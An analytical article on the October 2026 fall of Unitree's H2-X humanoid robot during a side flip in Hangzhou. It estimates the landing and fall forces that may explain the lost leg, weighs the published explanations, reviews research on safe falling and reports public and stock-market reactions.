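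The defence is much weaker for a guardian. 斯马克开源 compares a filmed success to a sprinter's best time of under 11 seconds, which doesn't mean the sprinter can run that fast at any time. Someone facing a knife needs the robot to work at that moment, on the first attempt and on whatever floor is there. The relevant figure is therefore the success rate under ordinary conditions, and a film of the best take contains almost no information about it. Unitree chose to present the H2-X as a guardian, so it is fair to ask for that figure.

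Other companies have begun to publish something closer to it. AgiBot (智元), a Chinese competitor, ran a retail installation in Wuhan for 18 days, eight hours a day. It reported 827 orders and a success rate of more than 97% in grasping goods, according to 斯马克开源. These are the company's own figures, and the task is a gentle one. If an order needed three grasps, a robot that succeeded in 97% of grasps would complete about 91% of orders without a slip. The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Figure counts a task as successful only if the robot completes all of it, while most manufacturers do not publish their criterion.

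Still, AgiBot's numbers include the failures and cover a stated period of ordinary operation, so customers can estimate how often someone will have to step in, which they cannot do from the H2-X film. AgiBot also announced a 24-hour livestream of six robots in a real convenience store for early November, in which it cannot choose among takes. Unitree could do something similar and keep its acrobatics by releasing the number of attempts for each scene or a reel of the failures.

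A stage performance also shows failures that could be edited out of a film, although it yields only one result at a time. The audience in Hangzhou saw the H2-X fall when it tried its side flip, which Unitree would presumably have cut from a video.

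## The fall in Hangzhou on 22 October and why the leg may have come off

The H2-X fell on Thursday 22 October 2026, at an event in Hangzhou that combined the World Physical AI Conference with a summit for Unitree's business partners. People in the audience filmed it, and their clips spread on Chinese social media. Most news reports came out between 24 and 26 October, and some don't give the date of the fall.

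### What happened on the mat

In *Unitree's newly launched H2-X Robot loses a leg in public demonstration* (2026), an article for the technology news site TechNode, Wu reported that a white H2-X was performing martial arts moves on a black cushioned mat. The robot came down from a side flip, failed to steady itself and fell to one side. Its right lower leg came off at the joint and ended up on the mat. 观察者网 and Bianews give much the same account but don't specify which leg. Since the lower leg came off, the break was almost certainly at or near the knee. None of the reports mentions anyone being injured.

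The sparks that some people described are much less certain. TechWeb, citing unnamed accounts, reports that the knee appeared to give off sparks as the robot hit the mat, but marks this as only suspected. Sparks would not be surprising, because the cables powering the ankle motors presumably run past the knee, and the H2's battery supplies up to 75.6 volts, enough for a brief flash if a live cable tears. Scraping metal could also produce sparks. Even if confirmed, sparks would be weak evidence about the cause, since almost any way of tearing off the leg would also tear the cables.

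Global Times wrote in its headline that the robot "stumbles", which understates what happened, since the H2-X ended up on the floor in two pieces. The headlines in 观察者网 and Bianews both use the phrase 甩断腿, roughly "flings its leg off", which misleadingly suggests that the swing of the flip tore the leg away. Both articles describe a robot that fell over and lost the leg in the process.

Unitree does not seem to have explained the accident by early December. Bianews found no public statement on 24 October, and Global Times contacted the company the next day but got no reply. According to Wu, Unitree had given no cause, investigation findings or plans for improvement by 26 October.

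Unitree could probably determine the cause quickly. It has the broken joint, and the robot's computer presumably recorded the joint angles, motor currents and body tilt up to the fall. Outsiders have only phone videos and the specifications of a related robot. Unitree's silence is weak evidence about the cause, because a company might keep quiet about either a serious design flaw or a single loose bolt.

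### Two failures and their order

The robot lost its balance and lost a leg, and either can happen without the other. For example, the G1 trained by Lei and colleagues could fall, get up and resume its movement. Better control makes falls rarer, while a stronger joint or a softer way of falling reduces the damage they cause.

The order matters because a leg that gave way at touchdown would itself have caused the fall, and the flip may have gone well enough until then. If the leg came off only when the body hit the mat, the flip went wrong for some other reason, and the force of touchdown did not cause the damage.

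The written descriptions of the footage suggest that the robot fell first and then lost its leg. 观察者网 describes a failed landing, then a sideways fall, then the loss of the leg. Wu and TechWeb both attribute the damage to the impact of the fall. But these are hardly three independent accounts, because TechWeb credits other media for its account, and Wu's explanation of the accident is so similar to TechWeb's that the two probably have a common source.

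A joint can also break before it visibly separates, because cables or a cover might briefly hold the lower leg roughly in place. A careful look at the footage could still help. Phones commonly record 30 frames per second, or one every 33 milliseconds (ms). A normal landing takes about 130 ms, so it fills only about four frames, and a part can easily snap between two of them. The fall takes longer, about 0.8 seconds if the robot topples like a rigid rod 1.8 m long from a 20° lean, or somewhat less if it is still turning from the flip.

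That leaves perhaps 15 to 25 frames for checking the right leg. If the shin bends sideways while the robot is still mostly upright, the joint broke at landing. If the shin stays in line with the thigh until the body hits the mat, the fall probably broke the joint.

The direction of the fall would also help explain why the leg came off, but none of the reports specifies it. If the robot fell to the right, its body landed on the right leg, which it lost. If it fell to the left, the right leg was on top and could have whipped down onto the mat, which would better fit the headlines about flinging.

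### The force of an ordinary landing

The method used above for the leap from the platform also works for a flip. Suppose a robot with the H2's mass of 70 kg falls 0.5 m and bends its legs to stop over 0.2 m. The average force from the ground is then

*F* = *mg*(1 + *h*/*d*) = 690 N × (1 + 0.5/0.2) ≈ 2,400 N

or 2.4 kN, three and a half times the robot's weight. The peak would be higher. TechWeb and Wu both mention landing forces of several thousand newtons, which is about right.

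An H2 should be able to absorb such a landing on two feet. Lowering its hips by 0.2 m from straight legs bends its knees by about 72°. Over that angle, two knees braking at the H2's published maximum torque of 360 N·m could absorb about 900 joules, and the landing requires only 480. Torque is a tighter limit than energy, because if the force stays constant, each knee needs about 370 N·m at the lowest point. The controller can keep the torque below the maximum by braking harder at the start, while the legs are nearly straight.

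If the robot landed on one foot, that knee would need about 740 N·m at the same depth, twice its maximum, and even at full torque throughout it could not quite absorb the energy. Unless the hip and ankle contributed a great deal, the robot would sink further and probably topple. In Unitree's 2025 film, the G1 landed its side flip mainly on its left leg. If the H2-X used a similar technique, a small error might well have made it lose its balance.

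None of this would take off a leg, because a knee folds when its motor is too weak for the load. The parts that hold the joint together also look strong enough for a straight landing. A solid steel pin 10 mm thick typically withstands about 25 to 40 kN before it shears, at least ten times the average force in the example. Even if the robot landed stiffly enough to stop within 5 cm, the average force would be only 7.6 kN.

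### Why a sideways force is more dangerous

A humanoid's knee is normally a hinge that bends in one plane. The motor can resist a force in that plane or yield to it in a controlled way, but it cannot do either when something pushes the shin sideways. The bearings, pins, bolts and housing then carry the whole load.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts two kinds of load separately when training a Unitree G1 to fall with less damage. Joint torque is the turning force required from the motor, and too much can overload the motor electrically. Joint reaction force is the force that neighbouring parts exert on each other, and it can be destructive even when the motor is doing nothing.

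The shin acts as a lever, so a sideways force at the foot produces a much larger force at the knee. If the H2's thigh and lower leg are equally long, its foot is about 52 cm from the knee, and a sideways force of 1 kN at the foot produces a bending moment of 520 N·m at the knee. If the parts that hold the joint together sit 6 cm apart, which is only a guess, they must supply two opposing forces of about 8.7 kN each, almost nine times the force at the foot. A sideways force of 2.4 kN, the average in the landing example, would put about 21 kN on each side of the joint, close to what might shear the steel pin.

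Unitree specifies crossed roller bearings at the H2's joint outputs, a type suited to such loads. Neighbouring rollers lie at right angles, so a single ring can withstand sideways forces and tilting as well as the ordinary load. The company does not publish how much tilting the bearings can take.

A side flip exposes the knees to sideways forces more than a backflip does. When a robot lands a backflip with some rotation left over, it tips forwards or backwards, and the hips, knees and ankles can all work against that. Leftover rotation from a side flip tips it sideways, which the hips and ankles have to correct without the knees. Unitree called the G1's side flip "even more challenging" than the H1's backflip, in text that Wevolver reproduced. An H2 also weighs twice as much as a G1 and is about 1.4 times as tall, so a comparable error produces nearly three times the bending moment at the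 knee.

The fall after the landing can be a harder impact than the landing itself. The H2's centre of mass might drop 0.8 m as the robot topples from standing, which would release 550 joules. The half-metre drop onto its feet releases 340 joules before touchdown. The robot also has no long limb on its side that can fold to slow the fall. If the mat and the body together stop the fall over 10 cm, the average force is 6.2 kN, about two and a half times the average force in the good landing. Much of that force would reach the hip, arm and shoulder, but if just a fifth of it hit the foot from the side, the bending moment at the knee would be about 650 N·m.

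A bad landing could produce a similar moment at the knee without any fall. If one foot took the full 2.4 kN and gripped the mat well enough to push sideways with half that force, the knee would have to withstand about 630 N·m. The estimates are therefore consistent with the leg breaking either before the fall or because of it, and the best reason to think that the fall broke it remains what people saw in the footage.

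The robot most likely landed with too much or too little sideways rotation, fell over, and levered off its own lower leg as its body came down. The landing may have damaged the joint first. This account also fits the film, in which the robot survived a much longer drop from the platform, because a forward roll keeps most of the load in the plane in which the knees bend.

### The published explanations

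On 25 October, TechWeb collected several possible causes from media reports and technical commentary: a control delay, an overloaded pin, carbon-fibre parts with little structural margin, and the difference between exerting force and absorbing it. Wu repeated most of them the next day. Some could explain why the robot fell and others why the leg came off, but both articles tend not to distinguish between the two.

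#### A delay of a few milliseconds

TechWeb suggests that sensor feedback arrived a few milliseconds late, and Wu suggests that the control software was slow to adjust the robot's posture. Either could disturb a landing, but a delay of a few milliseconds is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Controllers like those researchers use for the G1 issue new joint targets every 20 ms, so the delay would be shorter than the normal gap between commands. A robot landing at 3.1 m/s moves only about 16 mm in 5 ms.

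Meng and colleagues delayed a simulated G1's reactions by up to 200 ms, sometimes in combination with other faults, to make it fall while walking. Flips leave less room for error than walking, and even a short delay in the faster loop that controls the torques can make a stiff joint shake. But nobody has produced any evidence of a delay in Hangzhou.

The fall could have had many other causes. Meng and colleagues identified six main reasons for falls from experiments with real robots, then reproduced them in simulation. The right-hand column below adds what each might have looked like in a side flip.

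| Reason for the fall | How Meng and colleagues simulate it | Possible form in a side flip |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Errors 2 to 10 times as large as in training | The robot misjudges its tilt in the air |
| Outside force | A jolt of up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards, or 1 m/s sideways | Someone or something touches the robot |
| Foot slip | A sideways or forward shove of 1 m/s to the supporting foot | A foot slides on the mat at take-off |
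| Foot trip | Unfamiliar ground and obstacles up to 15 cm high | A foot catches a seam or fold in the mat |
| Delay | Up to 200 ms between sensing and action | The legs prepare for landing too late |
| Mismatch with the training model | Joint stiffness and damping at 0.2 to 3 times the normal value, centre of mass off by 10 cm | Hot or worn motors, or a new robot that differs from its simulated version |

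Meng and colleagues also say that real falls usually have several causes. That may well be true here, since small errors add up during a flip.

Neither TechWeb nor Wu considers the mat as a possible cause. A cushioned surface gives under the feet, so the robot may take off with slightly less height or spin than from a hard floor. On landing, a foot that sinks in unevenly tilts the ankle. The mat should have made little difference if Unitree's engineers trained and rehearsed the flip on a similar one, but it may have contributed to the fall if they added it for the show to protect the robot.

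#### An overloaded pin

According to TechWeb, a load-bearing pin in the leg joint may have sheared on landing. That is a plausible description of the damage, because all the reports describe the lower leg coming off at a connection rather than snapping mid-shin. This suggests that a part fastening the leg failed, such as a pin, a set of bolts or the bearing.

There is no public evidence that the part was a pin. The H2's specifications mention bearings at the joints but no pins, although a joint could easily contain both. The pin explanation also leaves unclear whether the break happened during the landing or the fall. A straight landing puts too little force on a sound steel pin to break it, so a strong sideways force would be needed, and the fall supplied one at least as readily as the landing did. Wu's article is a little inconsistent here, attributing the separation first to the sideways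 fall and then to the forces of landing.

A simpler possibility is that the joint was already damaged. A bolt may have worked loose, or a small crack may have grown during rehearsals, so that an impact the joint had survived many times could now break it. Engineers can often tell from the broken surface whether a crack grew gradually, because gradual growth tends to leave fine lines on the metal and a sudden overload does not. Unitree could check for these lines with a microscope in an afternoon. The cause would also matter to customers, since regular inspections can catch a loose bolt or a growing crack but can't fix a weak design.

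#### Carbon fibre and thin margins

TechWeb says the robot's legs very likely use carbon fibre or other light materials, which would leave little spare strength under extreme loads. A day later, Wu wrote without qualification that robot legs use carbon fibre extensively. Neither article gives a source for what the H2-X is made of.

The available specifications suggest that the H2-X does not contain carbon fibre. Unitree lists the same metals and plastics for the H2 Plus as for the H2, and no carbon fibre for either. The H2-X could use different materials, but the claim that it contains carbon fibre is a guess.

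The carbon-fibre explanation also fits the damage poorly. Carbon fibre is very strong for its weight, but it tends to break suddenly, where metal would often bend first. A carbon-fibre shin would therefore be a likely cause if it had snapped partway along. But this leg came off at the joint, where designers normally use metal for the bearing and its fastenings, whatever the shin is made of. The explanation is still possible, because the glue or bolts between a carbon-fibre tube and a metal end piece can fail.

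The more general argument about thin margins is stronger, and it does not depend on the material. An acrobatic robot needs light lower legs because it has to swing them quickly. When the leg is straight, a kilogram at the ankle is twice as far from the hip as a kilogram at the knee, and it is four times as hard to swing because resistance to rotation grows with the square of the distance. Designers therefore have a strong reason to remove weight from the lower leg, the part that came off. They would make it strong enough for the loads they expected, which may not have included the body landing on the leg from the side.

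#### Exerting force and absorbing it

TechWeb's last explanation is that exerting a force is different from absorbing one, a distinction already mentioned for the car lift and the leap. The article gives the H2-X's joint torque as 360 N·m, but that figure is for the H2.

The principle is sound, because the knee has to give way at the right rate on landing. In the landing example, the knees fold at an average of almost 10 radians per second, more than one and a half turns a second, while the motors brake them. The gears make this harder. A reducer that multiplies a motor's torque by 20 also makes the motor's spinning core 400 times as hard to accelerate from the joint side, so in the first instant of an impact the gears and bearings take the force before the motor can turn. Hard landings can also trip the overcurrent protection, as Wang and colleagues found with the G1, and a knee that loses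 motor power during a landing goes limp.

All this makes it a good explanation for the loss of balance. It is less convincing for the loss of the leg, because even a perfectly controlled motor could not resist a sideways force at the knee. Whether the leg comes off depends on how strong the joint is and how the robot falls.

According to Bianews, Unitree had promoted the H2-X as resistant to falls and impacts, though the other reports on the accident do not mention this. If Unitree did make that claim, a fall from the robot's own height onto a cushioned mat is about the mildest case it would have to cover. Unitree's film is evidence of some resistance to impact, but only in a landing that the robot was prepared for.

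### Wang Xingxing's remark on the same day

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, spoke at the conference on the day of the fall. According to 观察者网, he said the main obstacle for AI in robots is aligning a model's inputs and outputs with the actual machine. A model can generate a command, but the robot may not execute it accurately in a real environment. He said this is a particular problem when the robot touches objects, because both the sensor readings and the motor movements can be slightly off.

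TechWeb wrote that the accident confirmed Wang's remark, and quoted him as saying that a model's ability to generate difficult commands does not guarantee 100% accurate execution. This version leaves out the part about objects and sounds much more like a comment on acrobatics. But 观察者网 and Global Times, which also mention the remark alongside the accident, both say that Wang had "just" spoken about these challenges, so he was probably not responding to the fall. Global Times, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that Wang also said that day that he expected a breakthrough in physical AI within one to three years.

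Wang had used the same idea two months earlier, in a speech at the World Robot Conference on 20 August, to explain why robots are not yet useful in homes and factories. The Chinese news site 中华网 reported the speech in *王兴兴谈通用机器人发展 泛化能力成瓶颈* (2026). With enough data and special training, he said, a robot's success rate in a fixed setting can approach 100%, but it drops sharply when someone changes the object or the surroundings. A robot loses some accuracy every time it senses or moves, whereas a language model works entirely with numbers and loses almost none between input and output. As a result, the robot usually gets the general direction right and the fine details wrong.

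A rehearsed side flip on a prepared mat takes place in about as fixed a setting as possible, with no objects for the robot to handle and no decisions for it to make. By Wang's account, trained robots should do best in this kind of setting, although he was talking about manual tasks, and small errors have worse consequences in a flip than in picking up a cup.

The remark applies only in a broad sense. The controller commanded a landing that the robot did not execute, perhaps because its sensors or motors were slightly off. The same is true of almost any robot fall, so the remark does not help determine whether the cause was a slippery foot, a soft mat or a hot motor. It is even less relevant to the leg, because a joint that breaks under a sideways load is a mechanical failure, whatever the model commanded.

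### Teaching robots to fall

Since even good controllers fail sometimes, some researchers train robots to fall with less damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how people reflexively put out their hands, let the hips or knees take part of the impact, and protect the head. The paper adds that a robot can't simply copy them, because its rigid metal body absorbs impacts badly and does not heal. A robot's leg may therefore need replacing after a fall that would only bruise a person's.

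Meng and colleagues built their system for the G1 out of two neural networks. The first, a small one, runs alongside the robot's normal controller and uses the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements to predict whether a fall has become unavoidable. Each prediction takes less than half a millisecond. When the first network predicts a fall, the second takes over and moves the body into a better position for the impact.

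To train the predictor, the researchers disturbed a walking robot in simulation with one to three of the six faults at a time and recorded 81,920 attempts. They used the first two thirds of each recording as examples of safe movement and the last 100 ms before impact as examples of falling. They left out the stretch in between because it is hard to say exactly when a wobble turns into a fall.

The second network learned by trial and error, with penalties for the force of contact with the ground, the reaction forces in the joints, and excessive motor torque. The contact penalty depends on the body part. The head and hands have a weight of 1,000, the shins and shoulders 1, and the torso, thighs and elbows 0.5. The robot therefore learns to protect its head above almost everything else, and to land on a thigh rather than a shin when possible. Training started with simplified falls from random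 poses just above the ground and moved on to the more realistic falls that the predictor had flagged.

Compared with unprotected falls, the system reduced peak contact forces by 68.3% and peak joint torques by 78.4%, and prevented 99.3% of collisions involving vulnerable parts. The robot does this mainly by rolling and by spreading the impact over more time and more of its body, including in sideways falls. The false alarm rate was below one in a thousand.

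If the reduction in contact force carried over to the H2-X, the sideways moment of 650 N·m estimated for the knee would drop to about 200 N·m. But the system would first need a good deal of adaptation, because Meng and colleagues tested it on a robot half as heavy and trained the predictor on falls from walking. A robot is tilted and spinning fast even during a successful flip, so a predictor trained only on walking might wrongly detect a fall.

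Padding can help even if the robot doesn't predict the fall. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a way to design protectors for each joint. The researchers simulated falls after a push, a power loss, a slip and a collision with an obstacle, and used the peak force on each part of the robot to shape the padding. They laser-cut the padding into 208 flat patches that fit the curved joints, including 27 for each knee. Padding adds only a little stopping distance, but when that distance is short, a small increase can noticeably reduce the force. In the estimate for the sideways fall, 3 cm of additional give would reduce the average force from 6.2 to about 4.9 kN.

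Unitree has not disclosed whether the H2-X has any protection of this kind. The robot can evidently roll, as it did after the leap from the platform, but it began that roll on purpose and in the right posture. To save its leg in Hangzhou, it would have had to detect within a few tenths of a second that the landing had failed, abandon the routine and start a roll from whatever position it was in.

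## How people in China reacted, and what the share price does and does not show

The fall did not become news right away, so for about two days the public was reacting only to the promotional video. Most published reactions from that time are admiring.

### Praise for the video

On Thursday 22 October, a topic about the Unitree robot lifting a car to rescue people trended on Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform. Global Times reported that most users there were amazed. One, Wangxiumeihui, called the rescue application "very practical". Another recalled that three years earlier "this thing could hardly stand steady", and was looking forward to the next Spring Festival Gala, the New Year television show where Unitree's robots have performed several times.

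Some of the praise came with conditions. Lu Xixin thought robot guards were a natural development, but wrote that the key was control technology that made them do good and not harm. The fall raised a different concern, that the robot may be too fragile to help people. On X, Darius Dawid called the endurance figure impressive but expected autonomy, safety and reliability to matter too. "Now show us what this machine can do in real world," Dawid wrote. Global Times published the comment on the day of the fall, though a side flip on a mat does little to show how the robot would perform in the real world.

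Xinhua's *Meet "real-life robot superhero"* (2026), a short post from 19:00 that evening, praised the robot for taking a four-metre drop "in stride" and asked readers which move impressed them most. None of the reports gives the hour of the accident, so the H2-X may already have lost its leg when the post appeared. A Global Times article published two hours before the post quoted Wang Xingxing's speech at the same conference but did not mention the fall, so either the accident had not yet happened or the newspaper had not heard about it.

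### What people made of the fall

The best-known joke was that the guardian robot had failed to guard even itself. Bianews attributed it to many users on 24 October. The next morning, an investor with the screen name 悟道的韭菜 (2026) made much the same point on the stock forum of the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富), asking who would be rescuing whom. (The name means roughly "enlightened leek". Leeks are Chinese slang for small investors, because others keep harvesting them.)

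The joke has a serious point. People rely on a bodyguard or rescuer most when things go wrong, and a robot that breaks when it falls gives them another problem. A flip is not a fair test of a guard, because guards don't need to do somersaults. But an attacker might well knock a robot guard over, and it would then have to get back on its feet.

Other people wanted a better-built robot, including three Weibo users whom Global Times quoted on 25 October. Nana wrote that the mishap was no reason to reject robotics as a whole, but that both the motion algorithms and the mechanical design could be improved. Qiuyezhiyin called for a more rigid structure. The third user argued that engineers should test extensively and design for material strength and redundancy as well as speed.

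This is probably the most useful criticism, and Nana is right to mention both the lost balance and the lost leg. Asking for more rigidity is more doubtful than asking for more strength, because a stiffer robot can pass on more of a blow instead of absorbing it. More testing would help whichever explanation of the accident is right.

#### Failure as a normal part of development

Some Weibo users said glitches are natural as technology progresses. The strongest version of this argument is that engineers learn from failures, and that failures have minor consequences while robots are still mostly in laboratories and on stages. Market figures support the second point. 观察者网, citing the research firm IDC, reported that research and education, performances and government data collection accounted for 69% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. For most of these buyers, a broken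 leg means a repair bill and a delay.

According to Global Times, critics accepted that the H2-X was not yet a mass-produced product but still thought that Unitree should keep such errors to a minimum. Their position is reasonable, because although falls are part of laboratory work, a company can choose a routine it trusts for a show in front of business partners. Defending the fall as a normal part of development also depends on failures becoming rarer over time, and Unitree has published nothing that would let outsiders check this for the H2-X.

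On the Eastmoney forum, 股友9HC2687076 (2026) compared the fall to the frequent accidents of early self-driving cars, which did not stop the technology's progress. The post ends with patriotic slogans and dates the fall to the 21st, a day too early. The comparison works fairly well for the industry but is less reassuring for shareholders in a single company. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a little over a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, while other companies continued.

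#### Attitude or product

On the evening of 24 October, forum user 股友951015ng23 (2026) wrote that the leg should not have broken. The user argued that either Unitree had not taken the conference seriously, which would be a problem of attitude, or none of its earlier data had shown that the leg could break, which would be a problem with the product. The user considered both serious.

A third possibility, at least for the lost balance, is that Unitree knew the flip sometimes fails and accepted the risk. If the H2-X flipped as reliably as the smaller G1 did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, about one flip in 25 would fail, and a company could reasonably accept those odds. This explanation works less well for the leg, because if Unitree knew the robot might fall, it had good reason to find out beforehand what a fall would do to it.

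Lurenjie888 (2026) was hostile, called the flip a remote-controlled show, misdescribed it as a backflip, and asked what could justify Unitree's market value. There is no public evidence that an operator was directing the robot, and remote control would not explain why a leg came off. The complaint about the valuation has more substance, as Unitree's own warning to investors a day later showed.

### What a few posts can show

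This account of the reaction relies on very few quoted comments. Global Times quoted three posts about the fall, all asking for improvements. It quoted no jokes and nobody who considered glitches natural. Bianews quoted one joke and no defence of the robot. As a result, the public appears to have responded with constructive engineering advice in Global Times and to have mostly laughed in Bianews.

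Including the four forum posts, these are eight opinions from platforms with many millions of users. Neither outlet reported how many people took each side or how it had picked its examples. The forum writers may also have had money at stake. One of them, 悟道的韭菜, admitted to being nervous because Unitree had led the rise in robot shares. The posts are good evidence of which arguments people made, but not of how common each argument was.

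The press was fairly restrained. TechWeb and Bianews both stressed the contrast between the video and the fall. IT之家 (2026), in *网传宇树科技机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿*, gave only a short description. Wu gave the most considered judgement, writing that a single failure at a demonstration does not directly invalidate the broader technological approach. Wu argued that stability, fail-safe mechanisms and long-term reliability matter far more for robots that leave the laboratory than extreme movements in one performance. A fail-safe mechanism puts a machine into a safe state when something breaks, so a robot that loses power in one knee might sink to the ground instead of toppling onto someone.

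Wu's view is convincing for security and rescue, but less so for research laboratories, which care more about peak ability. The accident also revealed nothing new on this point, because Dawid had already named safety and reliability as deciding factors, based on the video alone, before the first press reports of the fall.

### Whether investors shrugged off the fall

Bianews added that the capital market was very optimistic about Unitree despite the accident. It said the shares rose against the trend and hit their daily limit the day after the leg came off. The shares did hit the limit, closing at 624 yuan on Friday 23 October, up 20% from 520 yuan on Thursday. Shares on Shanghai's technology board can normally gain no more than 20% in a day. But the rise is evidence of how investors viewed the robot's fall only if they had heard about it, and most of them probably had not.

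#### When the footage spread

Bianews published the earliest known press report at 9:32 on Saturday 24 October. 观察者网 followed at 12:05 and IT之家 at 14:56, crediting the news site Sina Tech. The stock exchange had closed at 15:00 on Friday and did not reopen until Monday.

Audience footage could have spread before the news did. Wu links to a clip on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The clip's 19-digit ID probably contains its upload time, because the first 32 bits of a 64-bit TikTok video ID store the time in seconds since the start of 1970. If Douyin uses the same format, someone uploaded the clip at 22:13 Beijing time on Friday, seven hours after trading ended.

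Someone else may have posted a clip before that. Wu writes that the footage spread quickly through industry channels as well as social media, and the business partners in the hall had seen the accident. Some traders may therefore have known about the fall by Friday morning, but there is no sign that the general public did, and the price reports from that day don't mention it.

#### What moved the shares on Friday

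The share price appears to have dipped early in the day. 东方财富网's *宇树科技-W10月23日龙虎榜数据* (2026), a summary of the day's trading, gives the gap between the highest and lowest price as 24.3% of Thursday's close. The highest price was the limit of 624 yuan, so the lowest must have been about 498 yuan, 4% below Thursday's close.

Nearly all other shares were falling when Unitree's dipped, so the dip can't easily be attributed to people who had seen the robot fall. 金融界's *20CM！688836，上市后首次涨停！A股“全线”飘红* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 shares were down before the market turned that afternoon, and more than 4,000 were up afterwards. The composite index of the technology board swung by 8.7% and finished 3.68% higher, so at its lowest it was down by as much as 5%, about the same as Unitree's dip.

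Unitree's shares rose with the market and with the robot industry, so their recovery was not "against the trend" either. They had passed 600 yuan by 14:10, according to 第一财经's *宇树科技股价突破600元关口* (2026), and reached the daily limit within the next ten minutes. 金融界 reported in *宇树科技封死首个20cm涨停* (2026) that an index of robot companies gained 4.1% that day and that several of its members also hit their limits. It linked the rally to growing hopes for AI that controls machines in the physical world. 每日经济新闻, which published *宇树科技20%涨停，成交额超40亿元* (2026), also reported that afternoon that regulators had signalled financial support for AI.

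The industry's rise explains only part of Unitree's gain, which was about 16 percentage points larger than the robot index's. The new robot and Wang's optimistic speech on Thursday may have helped. Unitree's shares were also rebounding already. *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元* (张, 2026) puts the closing price in mid-October at about 405 yuan. By the day of the robot's fall, the price had risen 28% in five trading days. More than half of that rise came on Monday 19 October, when the shares gained 16%, two days before Unitree released the video.

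The shares opened at 1,100 yuan on their first day of trading, 19 August, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Even after the jump to 624 yuan, they were still 43% below that price.

#### Trading after the news

Monday 26 October is a better test, because by then the story had been in the news for two days. The table shows the closing prices around the accident. The prices for 22, 27 and 28 October were calculated from the next day's percentage change, and the 27 October figure is approximate.

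| Date | Close (yuan) | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | 405 | Low point before the rebound |
| 22 October | 520 | The H2-X fell in Hangzhou |
| 23 October | 624 | Market and robot shares rallied |
| 26 October | 672 | First trading day after the press reports |
| 27 October | about 640 | |
| 28 October | 696 | Quarterly results came out after the close |
| 29 October | 662 | First trading day after the results |

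Unitree's shares rose 7.7% on Monday, while more than 3,100 other stocks fell, according to 金融界's *A股收报* (2026). 东方财富网's *午后异动！宇树科技股价一度重新站上700元大关* (2026) reported that Unitree's shares reached 737.5 yuan during the day before losing more than half of the gain. Investors who knew about the broken leg were evidently still willing to buy.

This is some evidence that they didn't consider the accident very important, but it is weaker than it looks. When a share hits its limit, as Unitree's did on Friday, some buyers usually can't get any and may try again on the next trading day, so part of Monday's rise could have come from Friday's unmet demand. Other robot companies' shares also rose again. 证券时报's *宇树科技自低点反弹超60%，603278，盘初7连板* (2026) mentioned a large robotics skills contest that had ended on Sunday as the relevant news. Without the accident, Unitree might have gained 10% instead of 7.7%, but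 nobody could detect an effect of that size in a share that often moves by 5% or more in a day.

Some of the financial press didn't mention the fall. On Monday morning, four days after the robot broke on stage, 中国证券报's *宇树科技，一度涨超9%，攀至A股第五高价股* (2026) reported the rise in Unitree's share price alongside the H2-X video and described the company's humanoids as moving quickly from stage performances to practical use.

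Unitree had to issue a notice that evening because its shares had outperformed the market by more than 30 percentage points over three trading days. 张 reports that the company said it had found no media reports or rumours that might greatly affect the share price and needed a response. This wording is fairly standard, but the notice came two days after the first articles about the leg. This suggests that Unitree did not think the accident was important to investors, or at least did not want to discuss it in the notice.

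The same notice gave investors other reasons for caution. Unitree's market value was 465 times its profit over the previous year, compared with an average of about 39 for its industry. The notice also covered the risk that the audience had seen in Hangzhou, but only in general terms, listing the stability of motion control among the problems that robots must overcome on the way from demonstrations to large-scale use.

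One fall might matter little financially. The H2-X was not yet on sale, so there were no known orders to lose, and repairing one robot costs almost nothing next to a market value of 272 billion yuan. But a price of 465 times profit only makes sense if humanoids eventually sell in very large numbers, which requires them to be reliable. Investors who thought the accident revealed a basic weakness would have had reason to sell. Many traders that week were probably not thinking that far ahead, though. On Monday alone, shares equal to 38% of those available for trading changed hands.

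The results on 28 October are a useful comparison because the timing is clear. Unitree announced after the close that third-quarter revenue had grown 70% from a year earlier while net profit had fallen 17%. The next morning the shares opened more than 6% lower (中新经纬, *宇树科技，开盘大跌超6%*, 2026), and they finished the day down 4.8%. Investors could therefore react quickly to bad news about Unitree, and the drop in profit had a more visible effect than the broken leg. On 2 November the shares fell by as much as 10% in early trading, but *宇树科技，盘中下跌10%* (卢, 2026) describes a general decline in robot shares and does not mention the H2-X.

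## What one fall says about the reliability of humanoid robots

One fall is weak evidence of how often the H2-X fails. With one known attempt and no successes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0 to 97.5%. The robot that fell in Hangzhou could be one that almost never lands this flip or one that misses about one landing in 40.

The fall is still some evidence about the robot's reliability. A failure is ten times as likely from a robot that fails 10% of its flips as from one that fails 1%. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely before the show should now be about 91% sure that the rate is 10%. People who already had relevant evidence should change their minds less. Wang and colleagues' G1 completed 53 of 55 flips, and a standard calculation that treats the H2-X as the same kind of machine lowers the expected success rate only from about 95% to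 93%. That assumption favors the H2-X, which is probably much heavier than the G1.

### How many trials it would take

If a robot fails with probability *f* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs enough attempts without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. For a failure rate of 1%, that takes 299 attempts, or 473 if one of them fails.

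| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no failure | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Even after 55 flips by the G1, its failure rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 12.5%. A manufacturer could estimate the rate much more precisely with 300 flips, which would take ten hours at one every two minutes. The result would apply only to the robot, software and floor tested, so it would be a less reliable guide after a major software update.

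The same arithmetic applies to the broken leg. The H2-X broke a lower leg in its one known fall, so the chance that such a fall breaks the robot is between 2.5% and 100%. Unitree's engineers have presumably seen many more falls in the laboratory and could narrow that range considerably.

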